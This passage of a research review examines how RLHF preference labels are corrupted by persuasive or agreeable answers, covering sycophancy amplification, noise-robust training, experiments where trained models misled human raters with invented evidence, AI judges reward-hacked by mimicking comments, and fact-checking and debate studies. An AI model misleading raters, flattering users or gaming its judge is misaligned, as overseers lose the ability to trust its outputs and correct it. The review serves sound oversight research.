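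Those scores would be expected to rise whatever they measured, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of 8. If the scores were random draws from a bell curve, the best of 64 would average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. A rising reward is therefore not evidence that answers are improving. The 0.335 is not good evidence of quality either, because clean models both chose and judged the answers, and no people rated them.

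Wu set all the swap rates by hand, so the experiment can't show how many labels justifications reverse. The study of human raters can't show this either, because its swaps left the stored labels unchanged. Wu also didn't choose pairs by how persuasive the answers were. A closer simulation of contamination would reverse a label only when the rejected answer had the more convincing explanation, so that the reward model could learn to favour such explanations.

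The 16.3% and 32.6% figures are hard to apply to commercial systems for two other reasons. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of HH-RLHF's original labels were wrong, and the swaps add to those errors. Commercial reward models are usually much larger, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters or more, and Wu acknowledges that they might tolerate more corruption or learn subtler shortcuts.

### When training amplifies a bias

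A bias in the reward affects a language model's answers only when the model is trained on that reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a behaviour more common. They focus on agreement with a user's false belief, but their main theorem applies to any behaviour. In the ideal case they analyse, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

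A behaviour becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with this multiplier among the answers the model gave before training. If each answer either agrees with the user or corrects them, agreement increases when

average of e^(r/β) among agreeing answers > average of e^(r/β) among correcting answers

When β is large and training is therefore gentle, it is enough to compare the average rewards of the two groups.

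Suppose a model writes persuasive but worse answers like B 30% of the time and better ones like A the rest of the time. As in the earlier example, the B answers score 0.3 higher. Training raises their share to 37% with β at 1 and to 90% with β at 0.1. Raters preferred B only 57% of the time, so strong training has turned a mild preference into nearly constant behavior. This can happen only if the model already wrote some answers like B before training.

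Stronger training can also reverse the effect. Correcting answers may have a higher average reward than agreeing answers, even though a few agreeing answers have extremely high rewards. As β shrinks, the exponential gives those few answers more weight, and agreement can increase.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward back to the raters' choices. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can give agreement an advantage. For each such pair, they take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the gap in reward scores that would produce this split. If the average is above zero, the reward favours agreement. This can differ from what raters prefer in most pairs. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs and 5% of the time in a tenth. The nine log-odds add up to 1.8 and the tenth is −2.9, so the average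 is negative and the reward favours correction. The result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can fit the raters' choices exactly, although the paper also gives a version that allows for some error.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Best-of-N selection then increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

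The 30% to 40% comes from answers that a model wrote under instructions to agree or correct, and it may write differently without those instructions. The experiment also started from finished reward models, so it does not show that the raters' choices caused the tilt. Shapira and colleagues suspect that raters favour answers that match their own beliefs. They conjecture that the bias would therefore be strongest when the person who writes a prompt also rates the reply, as with thumbs-up clicks.

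They also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing agreement, which is a penalty on answers that endorse a false belief. In the example with A and B, the equivalent penalty on B answers would be 0.3. Applying the penalty requires a program that can recognise the unwanted behaviour. Detecting agreement with a known false claim is difficult but possible, whereas detecting that an explanation is more persuasive than its answer deserves requires knowing how good the answer is.

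### What noise-robust training assumes

Several training methods try to cope with bad labels without identifying the behaviour behind them. Many of them build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that chance reverses every label with the same known probability e, which must be below 50%. They replace the usual penalty for a label with

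[(1 − e) × penalty for the recorded label − e × penalty for the opposite label] ÷ (1 − 2e)

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the penalty under the true label. In practice, developers don't know e, so they have to tune it.

Persuasive explanations don't affect labels the way random flips do. In the invented example, they cut A's share from 62% to 43%. Random flips would have to reverse 80% of labels to do that, which is far above the method's limit. If A had come with the more persuasive explanation instead, its share would have risen to 79%, which no flip rate can produce.

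Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the flip rate vary from pair to pair. They reversed 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback in a pattern based on features such as length, then trained a 1-billion-parameter language model. The model ranked 71% of clean test pairs correctly when trained with their method, compared with 48% with Chowdhury and colleagues' method. The test favoured their method because the artificial flips followed the kind of rule it was designed to learn.

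The features Xu and colleagues use also ignore the order of the two answers. For example, they include how much the lengths differ but not which answer is longer. The method can therefore learn that labels are unreliable when lengths differ greatly, but not that raters lean towards the longer answer. It would have the same difficulty if raters leaned towards the more persuasive one.

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, come closer to describing this kind of bias. They add a separate term δ to the score gap for each label:

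P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + δ)

In the example, δ would be −0.8. But the method assumes that δ is zero for most labels and penalises other values. If most pairs differ in persuasiveness, most labels need a correction, and training incurs a smaller penalty by building persuasiveness into the reward r, where one learned preference can account for many labels. The proof that the method recovers the true reward requires the number of corrupted labels to grow more slowly than the dataset, so it doesn't cover a bias that affects a constant share of labels.

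The method may still reduce the harm from a shared bias. Bukharin and colleagues tested it in simulated robot-control tasks with raters who all gave too much weight to the latest part of a movement, and it outperformed standard RLHF on every task. They did not test anything like a persuasive explanation.

Other methods remove suspicious data. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) addresses an attacker who deliberately reverses selected labels, and it removes or down-weights the pairs where a reversal would affect training most. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) keeps a fixed share of the labels, choosing those that best fit a single reward function. This works if the wrong labels are a minority that fits badly. If 57 of every 100 raters choose B because of its explanation, the 43 correct votes for A fit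 badly, and the method would tend to discard them.

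## The approval-training experiment: models that become more convincing without becoming more correct

These methods all treat preference labels as a finished dataset. In practice, developers train a model on the labels and may then ask raters to judge the new model's answers. Suppose raters tend to accept answers about leases that cite a clause, whether or not the clause applies. The reward model learns to score these citations highly, and training makes them more common. In the next round, nearly every answer, right or wrong, cites a clause, so raters make more mistakes even though they are just as careful. If the developer trains on those labels too, the problem can grow.

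This feedback loop occurs only if the highly rewarded answers also persuade people. They may not, because a model can find answers that a reward model scores highly but any person would reject.

### Agreeable answers in preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found early evidence that raters reward something other than quality in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters favoured truthful answers too.

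Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions. For each one, a model wrote one answer that agreed with it as convincingly as possible and another that corrected it and explained why. Five raters, who could not look anything up, compared the two. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the answer agreeing with the misconception higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections with explanations higher than the agreeing answer, but still favored the agreeing answer for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. An explanation can therefore help a true answer as well as a false one. Authorship could also account for some of the difference, because people wrote the corrections without explanations and a model wrote the other answers.

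Training on these preferences had mixed effects. Using the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues measured. Two kinds increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began.

In later work, raters' preference for agreement looks weaker and more uneven. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. They had an AI grader judge how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena votes and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with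 raters from five countries.

Much of this preference appeared where agreement was appropriate. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the claim that raters generally prefer agreement. The strength of the preference seems to depend on who the raters are, what they are rating and what instructions they receive.

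### Three rewards and two tasks

Agreeing with the user is only one way to win approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training makes a model better at convincing raters of wrong answers in general. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. It separates three rewards:

- true correctness, written R*, which is whether the answer matches a trusted answer key
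- human judgement, R^human, which is whether a rater with limited time accepts the answer
- the training proxy, R^train, which is an automatic score that stands in for human judgement during training

Developers want the first, but training directly increases only the third. The experiment measured what happened to the other two.

In the reading task, Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. It chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice, so the task tests justifications directly. Wen and colleagues trained the model separately with two proxies: a reward model that had learned from people's ratings of arguments about the same kind of question, and another that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes.

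In the programming task, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, 34 on average. There weren't enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Passing the two tests correlated with raters' judgments at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters. Correctness correlated with raters' judgments at only 0.49.

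Thirty-five people hired through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage but had only three minutes, far too little time to read all of it. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. None of the raters knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The researchers had dismissed 10 of the 45 people they first hired for reading and 10 of the 20 for programming, in some cases for blindly agreeing with the model or for careless work. The remaining raters were therefore probably harder to mislead than typical ones.

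Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading answer and $1.50 for an incorrect one. For programs, a fully confident verdict earned $9 if correct and $1 if incorrect, a verdict with 75% confidence earned $4 if correct and $2 if incorrect, and "unsure" earned $2. A rater with no idea whether a program worked would earn $5 on average by guessing with full confidence, but $2 by answering "unsure". As Wen and colleagues warn, the confidence ratings are not true probabilities. The pay was the same for both versions of the model, so it can't easily explain a difference between them.

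### More approval without more accuracy

In all three versions of the experiment, raters approved of more answers after training, but the share of correct answers barely increased. The last column of the table covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training proxy | Change in approval (percentage points) | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
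|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this kind of question | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

The approval and error figures also show roughly how raters treated correct answers. If p is the share of answers that are correct, and H and F are the shares of right and wrong answers that raters accept, then

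approval = pH + (1 − p)F

error = p(1 − H) + (1 − p)F

approval − error = p(2H − 1)

F drops out of the last line and p hardly moved, so a change in the gap between approval and error must come mainly from H. In programming, approval and error both rose by about 14 points, so raters accepted about as many correct programs as before. If half of the reading answers were correct, acceptance of correct answers rose by about 2 points with the Chatbot Arena reward model and fell by about 10 with the other one. The raters had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not simply more lenient.

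After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used evidence, some of it invented, that looked more relevant. Its wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple tests that raters wrote. The programming result shows that training against a weak check can produce work that passes similar checks by people. It isn't evidence about justifications, because a program contains no argument for its own correctness.

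Wen and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. A few gullible raters could not have caused the result, because between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the version of the experiment, made more mistakes after the model was trained. The raters also did not put in less effort. They used the full three minutes for reading both before and after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

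The researchers also trained models on true correctness instead of a proxy. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled raters much less often than those of models trained on a proxy. This suggests that flaws in the proxy caused the problem, and that reinforcement learning does not always make wrong answers more convincing.

### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll critiqued the experiment based on its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in December 2025 and later presented at ICLR 2026. They found that the reward models in the reading task never received the passage. These models scored the answer from the question, the two options and the argument, so they could not check the argument against the text.

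The language model saw only the beginning of each passage during training. GPT-4o rated this part insufficient to settle the question in 86% to 88% of cases. If the model had answered the remaining 12% or so correctly and guessed the rest, it would have scored about 56%, so answering correctly where possible would have gained it little. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, their trained models each favored one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time.

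They then fixed the version that used Chatbot Arena preferences. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before choosing an answer. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the limited information was part of the design, because human raters often work with limited information too. The original researchers also said that training software commonly shortens long texts, and that they never instructed, trained or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive people. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these choices. An appendix does list the reward models' inputs, and the passage is not among them, but a reader could easily miss why this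 matters.

The critique seriously weakens the paper's claim to have studied a standard form of training, because a developer who had the passages would normally give them to the reward model. The reading results are still informative about cases where whoever assigns the reward can't check the evidence, such as when a rater judges an answer about a lease without having the lease. The results are a poor guide to tasks where the evidence is available and easy to check.

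No human raters judged the repaired model's answers, so the critique doesn't show that it had stopped misleading people. The model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and its arguments for those wrong answers may have become more convincing. In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and new prompts but removed the full passages again. Accuracy stayed near chance while the reward rose. They don't count this as reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) because accuracy did not fall. But a rising reward with no gain in accuracy is what we would expect if the arguments were becoming more persuasive.

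These objections apply less to the programming result, because the reward depended on running the program. But the training setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense code that was harder for raters to follow, though they did not retrain a model on this task.

### Later models and AI judges

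Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found a similar pattern in a much more capable model. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as an AI judge. The judge's approval kept rising, but the model's accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell, and the judge became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Missing information can't explain this result, because the judge saw the whole problem. Training with a critic that argued against each solution made the decline much slower.

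Without the critic, the model learned to add comments written to look like the judge's own. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. People would probably notice such comments, so the experiment is weak evidence of how strongly training would affect human raters. Kenton and colleagues also tried having the judge compare two solutions instead of scoring one, and the model learned to exploit the judge even faster. This result gives no reason to think comparisons are the safer format for preference labels.

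Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used AI judges to train models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". On the training questions, the judge that had trained a model accepted that model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points, which suggests that the model had mostly memorised the particular mistakes its judge rewarded.

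The form of an answer did carry over. When the reward favoured long answers, models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. In the lease example, this suggests a model rewarded for a false claim about one break clause might not repeat that claim elsewhere, but could still learn to cite clauses when answering questions about other leases. Persuasive habits would then spread through the feedback loop more easily than individual errors.

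Neither of these experiments used human raters, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the original study. The direct evidence that this kind of training makes people worse judges of a model's output therefore comes from 45 raters and two small, old models. Wen and colleagues also trained each model only once. They did not train another model on the misled raters' verdicts, so their experiment does not show whether the effect would grow over further rounds.

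### Misleading without intent

In earlier experiments on misleading models, researchers often induced the behaviour on purpose. Sharma and colleagues, for example, instructed a model to write the convincing wrong answers for their raters, but Wen and colleagues gave no such instruction. Chandna and colleagues' objection doesn't change this, because if the missing passages were a mistake, Wen and colleagues produced a misleading model by accident, which makes it more plausible that a developer could do the same.

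Wen and colleagues tested a method that looks for signs of misbehaviour in a model's internal activity. It had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, at spotting the flawed programs of a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the model that had only learned to win approval.

Training can also undermine a developer's check on the raters themselves. Suppose a developer tests raters on programs with known answers and finds that they accept 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. After training, she estimates the share of correct programs from the raters' approval, allowing for those error rates:

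estimated share correct = (approval − 0.30) ÷ (0.80 − 0.30)

Suppose that 35% of the programs are correct both before and after training, but raters now accept 48% of the wrong ones. The rates at which raters accept wrong programs before and after training are close to those Wen and colleagues measured. Approval rises from 47.5% to 59.2%, and the share of correct programs calculated with the formula is 58%. The developer would conclude that training had greatly improved the model when it had not improved. To avoid this, she would have to test the raters again on the trained model's answers to questions with a trusted answer key.

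## The fact-checking assistant: which parts of a model's output help raters and which mislead them

A developer with a trusted answer key can also find out which parts of a model's output make raters more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) did this at Google DeepMind with an AI fact-checking assistant. They showed different parts of the assistant's work to different groups of raters and compared each group with raters who worked without the assistant.

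The raters judged single sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, when the chatbot was still called Bard. In a typical case, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the rater decides whether phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three specially trained people had judged each of the 1,918 sentences accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as the answer key.

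The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained to check facts in steps. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded badly formatted runs. Among the runs they kept, the most common verdict became the assistant's answer, and the share of runs that gave that verdict became its confidence.

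Over the whole set, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%, so most raters could have improved by copying it. Jain and colleagues therefore focused on the 280 sentences for which its confidence was 62% or less. It was right on only 60.5% of these, and unaided raters did better. Using the majority vote of unaided raters for these 280 sentences and the assistant's verdict for the rest raised accuracy over the whole set to 89.3%. Dividing the work this way gives people the sentences on which the assistant is least reliable.

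### Evidence, reasoning and verdicts

The main experiment had ten groups, with an average of 72 people from Prolific in each and nobody in more than one. Every rater could search the web. One group had no other help. The other nine also saw either some combination of the assistant's search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence score, or two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. These nine groups also saw warnings that this material could be misleading.

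Jain and colleagues tested whether raters trusted the assistant too much or too little. They defined over-reliance as doing worse with the assistant than without it on sentences it gets wrong, and under-reliance as still giving the wrong answer on sentences it gets right. The under-reliance test is stricter because it compares raters with perfect accuracy instead of with the unaided group, and raters showed some under-reliance with every display.

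The table gives the share of correct ratings for three of the groups. The 45% follows from the other two percentages in its row and the assistant's 60.5% accuracy.

| What raters saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | All 280 sentences | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 0.85 | −0.13 |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
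| The same, plus reasoning and a verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 0.95 | −0.60 |

Adding reasoning and a verdict to the evidence helped raters most where the assistant was right and harmed them most where it was wrong. Compared with the unaided group, these raters were 14.7 points more accurate on the 60.5% of sentences the assistant got right and about 16.5 points less accurate on the other 39.5%. Over all 280 sentences, they finished about 2.5 points ahead, a difference that chance could easily explain. Evidence alone gave a smaller gain where the assistant was right but did not lower accuracy where it was wrong, and those raters finished six points ahead of the unaided group.

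The last two columns apply signal detection theory, counting a rating that matches the assistant's verdict as accepting it. Raters who saw only the evidence became better at telling the assistant's right verdicts from its wrong ones, even though they never saw the verdicts. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict became only slightly better at this, but much more willing to agree with the assistant. This is close to what we would expect if the justification persuaded raters without informing them.

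Majority voting would magnify the shared errors, as it did with suggested labels. If five raters judged each sentence independently, with the accuracy rates in the table, their majority would be right about 80% of the time without help, 86% with evidence, and 75% with reasoning and a verdict. Showing reasoning and a verdict would therefore make the majority less accurate than giving no help, even though it made individual raters slightly more accurate. Real sentences vary in difficulty, so voting would help less than this calculation suggests, but the reversal doesn't depend on the exact figures.

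Over-reliance also appeared when raters saw only a verdict and a confidence score. The scores on these sentences were between 50% and 62%, and the instructions explained what they meant, so telling raters that the assistant was unsure did not prevent over-reliance. Where the assistant was wrong, raters who saw only a verdict, or reasoning without a verdict, also did worse than the unaided group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment can't isolate one harmful part of the output, because some of these results fell just on either side of the significance threshold and because reasoning usually reveals the verdict, for example by saying that multiple sources confirm a claim.

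The harm from verdicts is better established than the benefit of evidence. Raters made more errors after seeing wrong verdicts with reasoning, and that increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. Evidence was the only one of nine displays that significantly beat the unaided group in overall accuracy, but with nine comparisons, one result of that size would not be very surprising by chance. Raters shown evidence were also not significantly more accurate overall than raters shown reasoning with a verdict.

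The choice of quotations can also favor a conclusion. This assistant chose its quotations to support its reasoning, and a different choice could have misled people. Jain and colleagues used a program to check that every quotation appeared word for word in the search results, which rules out the invented evidence that Wen and colleagues found in their trained model's arguments. Jain and colleagues also point out that the evidence may have been sound on many sentences where the verdict was wrong. We can therefore learn little from their results about quotations that are themselves misleading.

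Paying raters for accuracy did not stop the assistant from misleading them. In a further experiment, raters earned double their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. On the sentences the assistant got wrong, this bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%, apparently because they tried harder. But raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters offered the same bonus.

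### What changed when the raters had practised

Jain and colleagues later retested the same pool of raters, with an average of 471 people in each of four groups. By then many of them had done more fact-checking, and unaided accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Showing raters evidence no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy. Raters who saw the full output, including the verdict and confidence score, were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than those who worked alone. Showing the same output without the confidence score made no significant difference.

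Better raters can gain less from a correct verdict and lose more from a wrong one. The 70.0% is almost the same as the 69.8% that less practised raters scored with reasoning and a verdict. If those two displays are comparable, raters relied largely on the assistant's output instead of their own skill, and improving that skill made little difference to their ratings.

Practice may also explain much of the paper's most impressive gain, as Jain and colleagues partly acknowledge. Between the two waves, the researchers collected more ratings with evidence, used the majority vote for the 280 sentences and took the assistant's verdict for the rest. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, two points better than the one with unaided raters from the first wave. But the evidence round was open to people who had done the task before. When practised raters later did the same job, the combination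 reached 90.3% without any help and 90.5% with evidence.

### Evidence next to an explanation

An earlier experiment found a similar contrast with a weaker model. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had 80 people judge claims written to fool fact-checkers. Some participants saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and others saw a short explanation that ChatGPT had written from those passages. ChatGPT's explanations reached the right answer 78% of the time. The table shows participants' accuracy, split by whether ChatGPT's explanation was right.

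| What participants saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were about equally accurate with the passages (73%) and the explanation (74%), but they took two and a half minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the explanation. A developer who looked only at average accuracy and time would choose the explanation, and would then collect wrong labels on most of the claims the explanation got wrong.

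Seeing the passages as well as the explanation did not undo this. People who had both took as long as those who had only the passages, so they were probably reading the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, they were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw only the passages. With 16 people per group, a difference of that size is uncertain, but it is consistent with the Google DeepMind results, where the raters misled by a verdict could also see the quotations.

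People who look for evidence themselves can have the same difficulty once they have read an answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave participants long answers from GPT-4 and let them research the questions online. Participants became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. The likely cause is confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that fits what one already believes. Anchoring on the answer could also have contributed.

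A more recent experiment had less worrying results. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, along with its level of certainty and two pieces of evidence they could click to open. One group also saw an explanation of each verdict, another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. People accepted 35.5% of the wrong verdicts without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict, and 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty. These differences were not significant.

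Explanations made people less likely to open all the evidence. In the group without explanations, 83% opened every piece, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them. People evidently treated an explanation as a partial substitute for checking, but this didn't measurably increase the number of mistakes. Some of this experiment's results also appear in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, so the two works are not separate evidence.

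Several differences could explain why Warren and colleagues found no harm. Everyone in their experiment saw the verdict, so they measured only what an explanation adds to it. Jain and colleagues instead compared their displays with no assistance. Warren and colleagues' participants also chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, which gave people who were unsure a safe option that a rater choosing "accurate" or "inaccurate" doesn't have. And the explanations quoted the evidence, which may have made mismatches between the explanation and the evidence easier to notice.

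### Reasoning that raters like and reasoning they can check

Raters can't always have evidence without reasoning. A solution to a mathematics problem is mostly reasoning, so the rater has to read it, and its layout may affect how well she can check it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six layouts in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, a study of 50 people recruited through announcements in university classes.

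GPT-5 answered arithmetic, logic and factual questions in six formats. The researchers kept only the problems it solved correctly in every format, then planted a single error in some of the solutions. Each participant looked for errors in six versions of one problem, some of them faulty, and later said which format they preferred overall. The table covers the four formats with the most votes.

| Format | Preferred by | False alarms on correct solutions | Planted errors located |
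|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Together, the three more structured formats won 62% of the votes, but people found errors most reliably in the plain text and raised the fewest false alarms there. The series of smaller problems received the most votes as the best format for critical evaluation, yet it produced the highest rate of false alarms. A developer who chose a rating display by asking raters which one helped them could easily choose the wrong one.

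Each format received at most 50 judgements, divided between correct and faulty versions, so the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% amounts to only a few answers. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, so a correct version could reveal the error in a faulty one. For the factual questions, the researchers planted errors in only two of the formats, so the formats were not tested in quite the same way. The difference in error-finding between plain text and the plan is large enough to take seriously, but the plan's lead in popularity is only two people.

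Participants also gave plain text the highest ratings for how much they would rely on it. This does not show that plain text is safer in every respect, because Lim and colleagues planted errors in the reasoning of correctly solved problems and did not test whether people would accept a wrong final answer. A model that has learned to win approval might also write plain steps whose errors are harder to spot than those in GPT-5's steps.

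### Two opposed cases

If a persuasive argument sways raters towards its conclusion, an argument for the other side might counteract it. AI researchers have studied this idea, called debate, since 2018. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, and a person or another model decides between them.

In the Google DeepMind experiment, one group saw two complete outputs from the assistant, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. These raters showed no over-reliance, but they also did no better than unaided raters when the assistant was right. Their overall accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below the unaided group's 67.3% and significantly below the 73.3% of the group that saw only evidence. Both outputs included quoted evidence, so adding the arguments seems to have removed the benefit of the quotations. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have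 given up on reading the text, which was twice as long as in any other display. They also had not trained the assistant to argue for both sides.

The choice of sentences could also explain this result. On these 280, the assistant's runs had split almost evenly between the two verdicts, so it could easily produce a case for either one. For each side, the researchers showed the run that a reward model scored highest. Raters would have learned little from two about equally convincing cases. From a single verdict, they at least learn which way the assistant leans, and that lean was right 60.5% of the time. Raters who see two opposed cases don't get this information, so they aren't misled when the assistant is wrong, but they also lose its help when it is right.

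Si and colleagues found the same trade-off. Showing people explanations for and against a claim, instead of ChatGPT's single explanation, raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% when the single explanation was wrong but lowered it from 87% to 73% when it was right. Since the single explanation was right on 78% of claims, this implies an overall accuracy of about 69% with both explanations, five points lower than with the single explanation.

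One of the claims people checked was that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers for wins. When arguing against the claim, ChatGPT correctly said that he ranks fifth, but when arguing for it, ChatGPT repeated that he ranks third and attributed this to Wikipedia. Someone without the source had no good way to choose between the two. In about a quarter of the reasons people gave, they said that both explanations supported the same answer, which happened because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the wrong side. A more capable model would fail in this way less often, so people would have fewer such clues.

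Other experiments with human judges have found that debate helps. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a conversation with a single AI advocate.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a larger gain on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, is likely to accept a false account of how the United States regulated them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, with up to 100 words in each of three turns.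 Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while it went from 51.3% to 48.8% in the group that talked with a single advocate.

The debate group started well below chance, so it had more room to improve. The groups finished nine points apart, but the percentages suggest that each had fewer than a hundred people, so a gap of that size could be random variation. The improvement within the debate group is better evidence than the comparison between the groups.

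These results are compatible with the failure of opposed cases at Google DeepMind because the studies compared debate with different alternatives. Carro and colleagues assigned the single advocate to argue for the true statement in some conversations and the false one in others. People therefore could not use its side as evidence of the right answer, and lost no such evidence when they saw a debate instead. Jain's assistant and Si's ChatGPT argued for the answers they had reached themselves, which were right more often than not. Whether debate beats a single justification therefore depends partly on how often the model is right when it chooses its own side. Models usually do choose their own side when developers train them on ratings of their own answers.

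Debate can also help by bringing out facts that the judge doesn't have. In earlier work reviewed by Carro and colleagues, debate beat a single advocate when the debaters could draw on a text that the judge couldn't see, but short debates without full access to the information did not improve judges' accuracy. People who could already search the web, like the Google DeepMind raters, had less to learn from the debaters.

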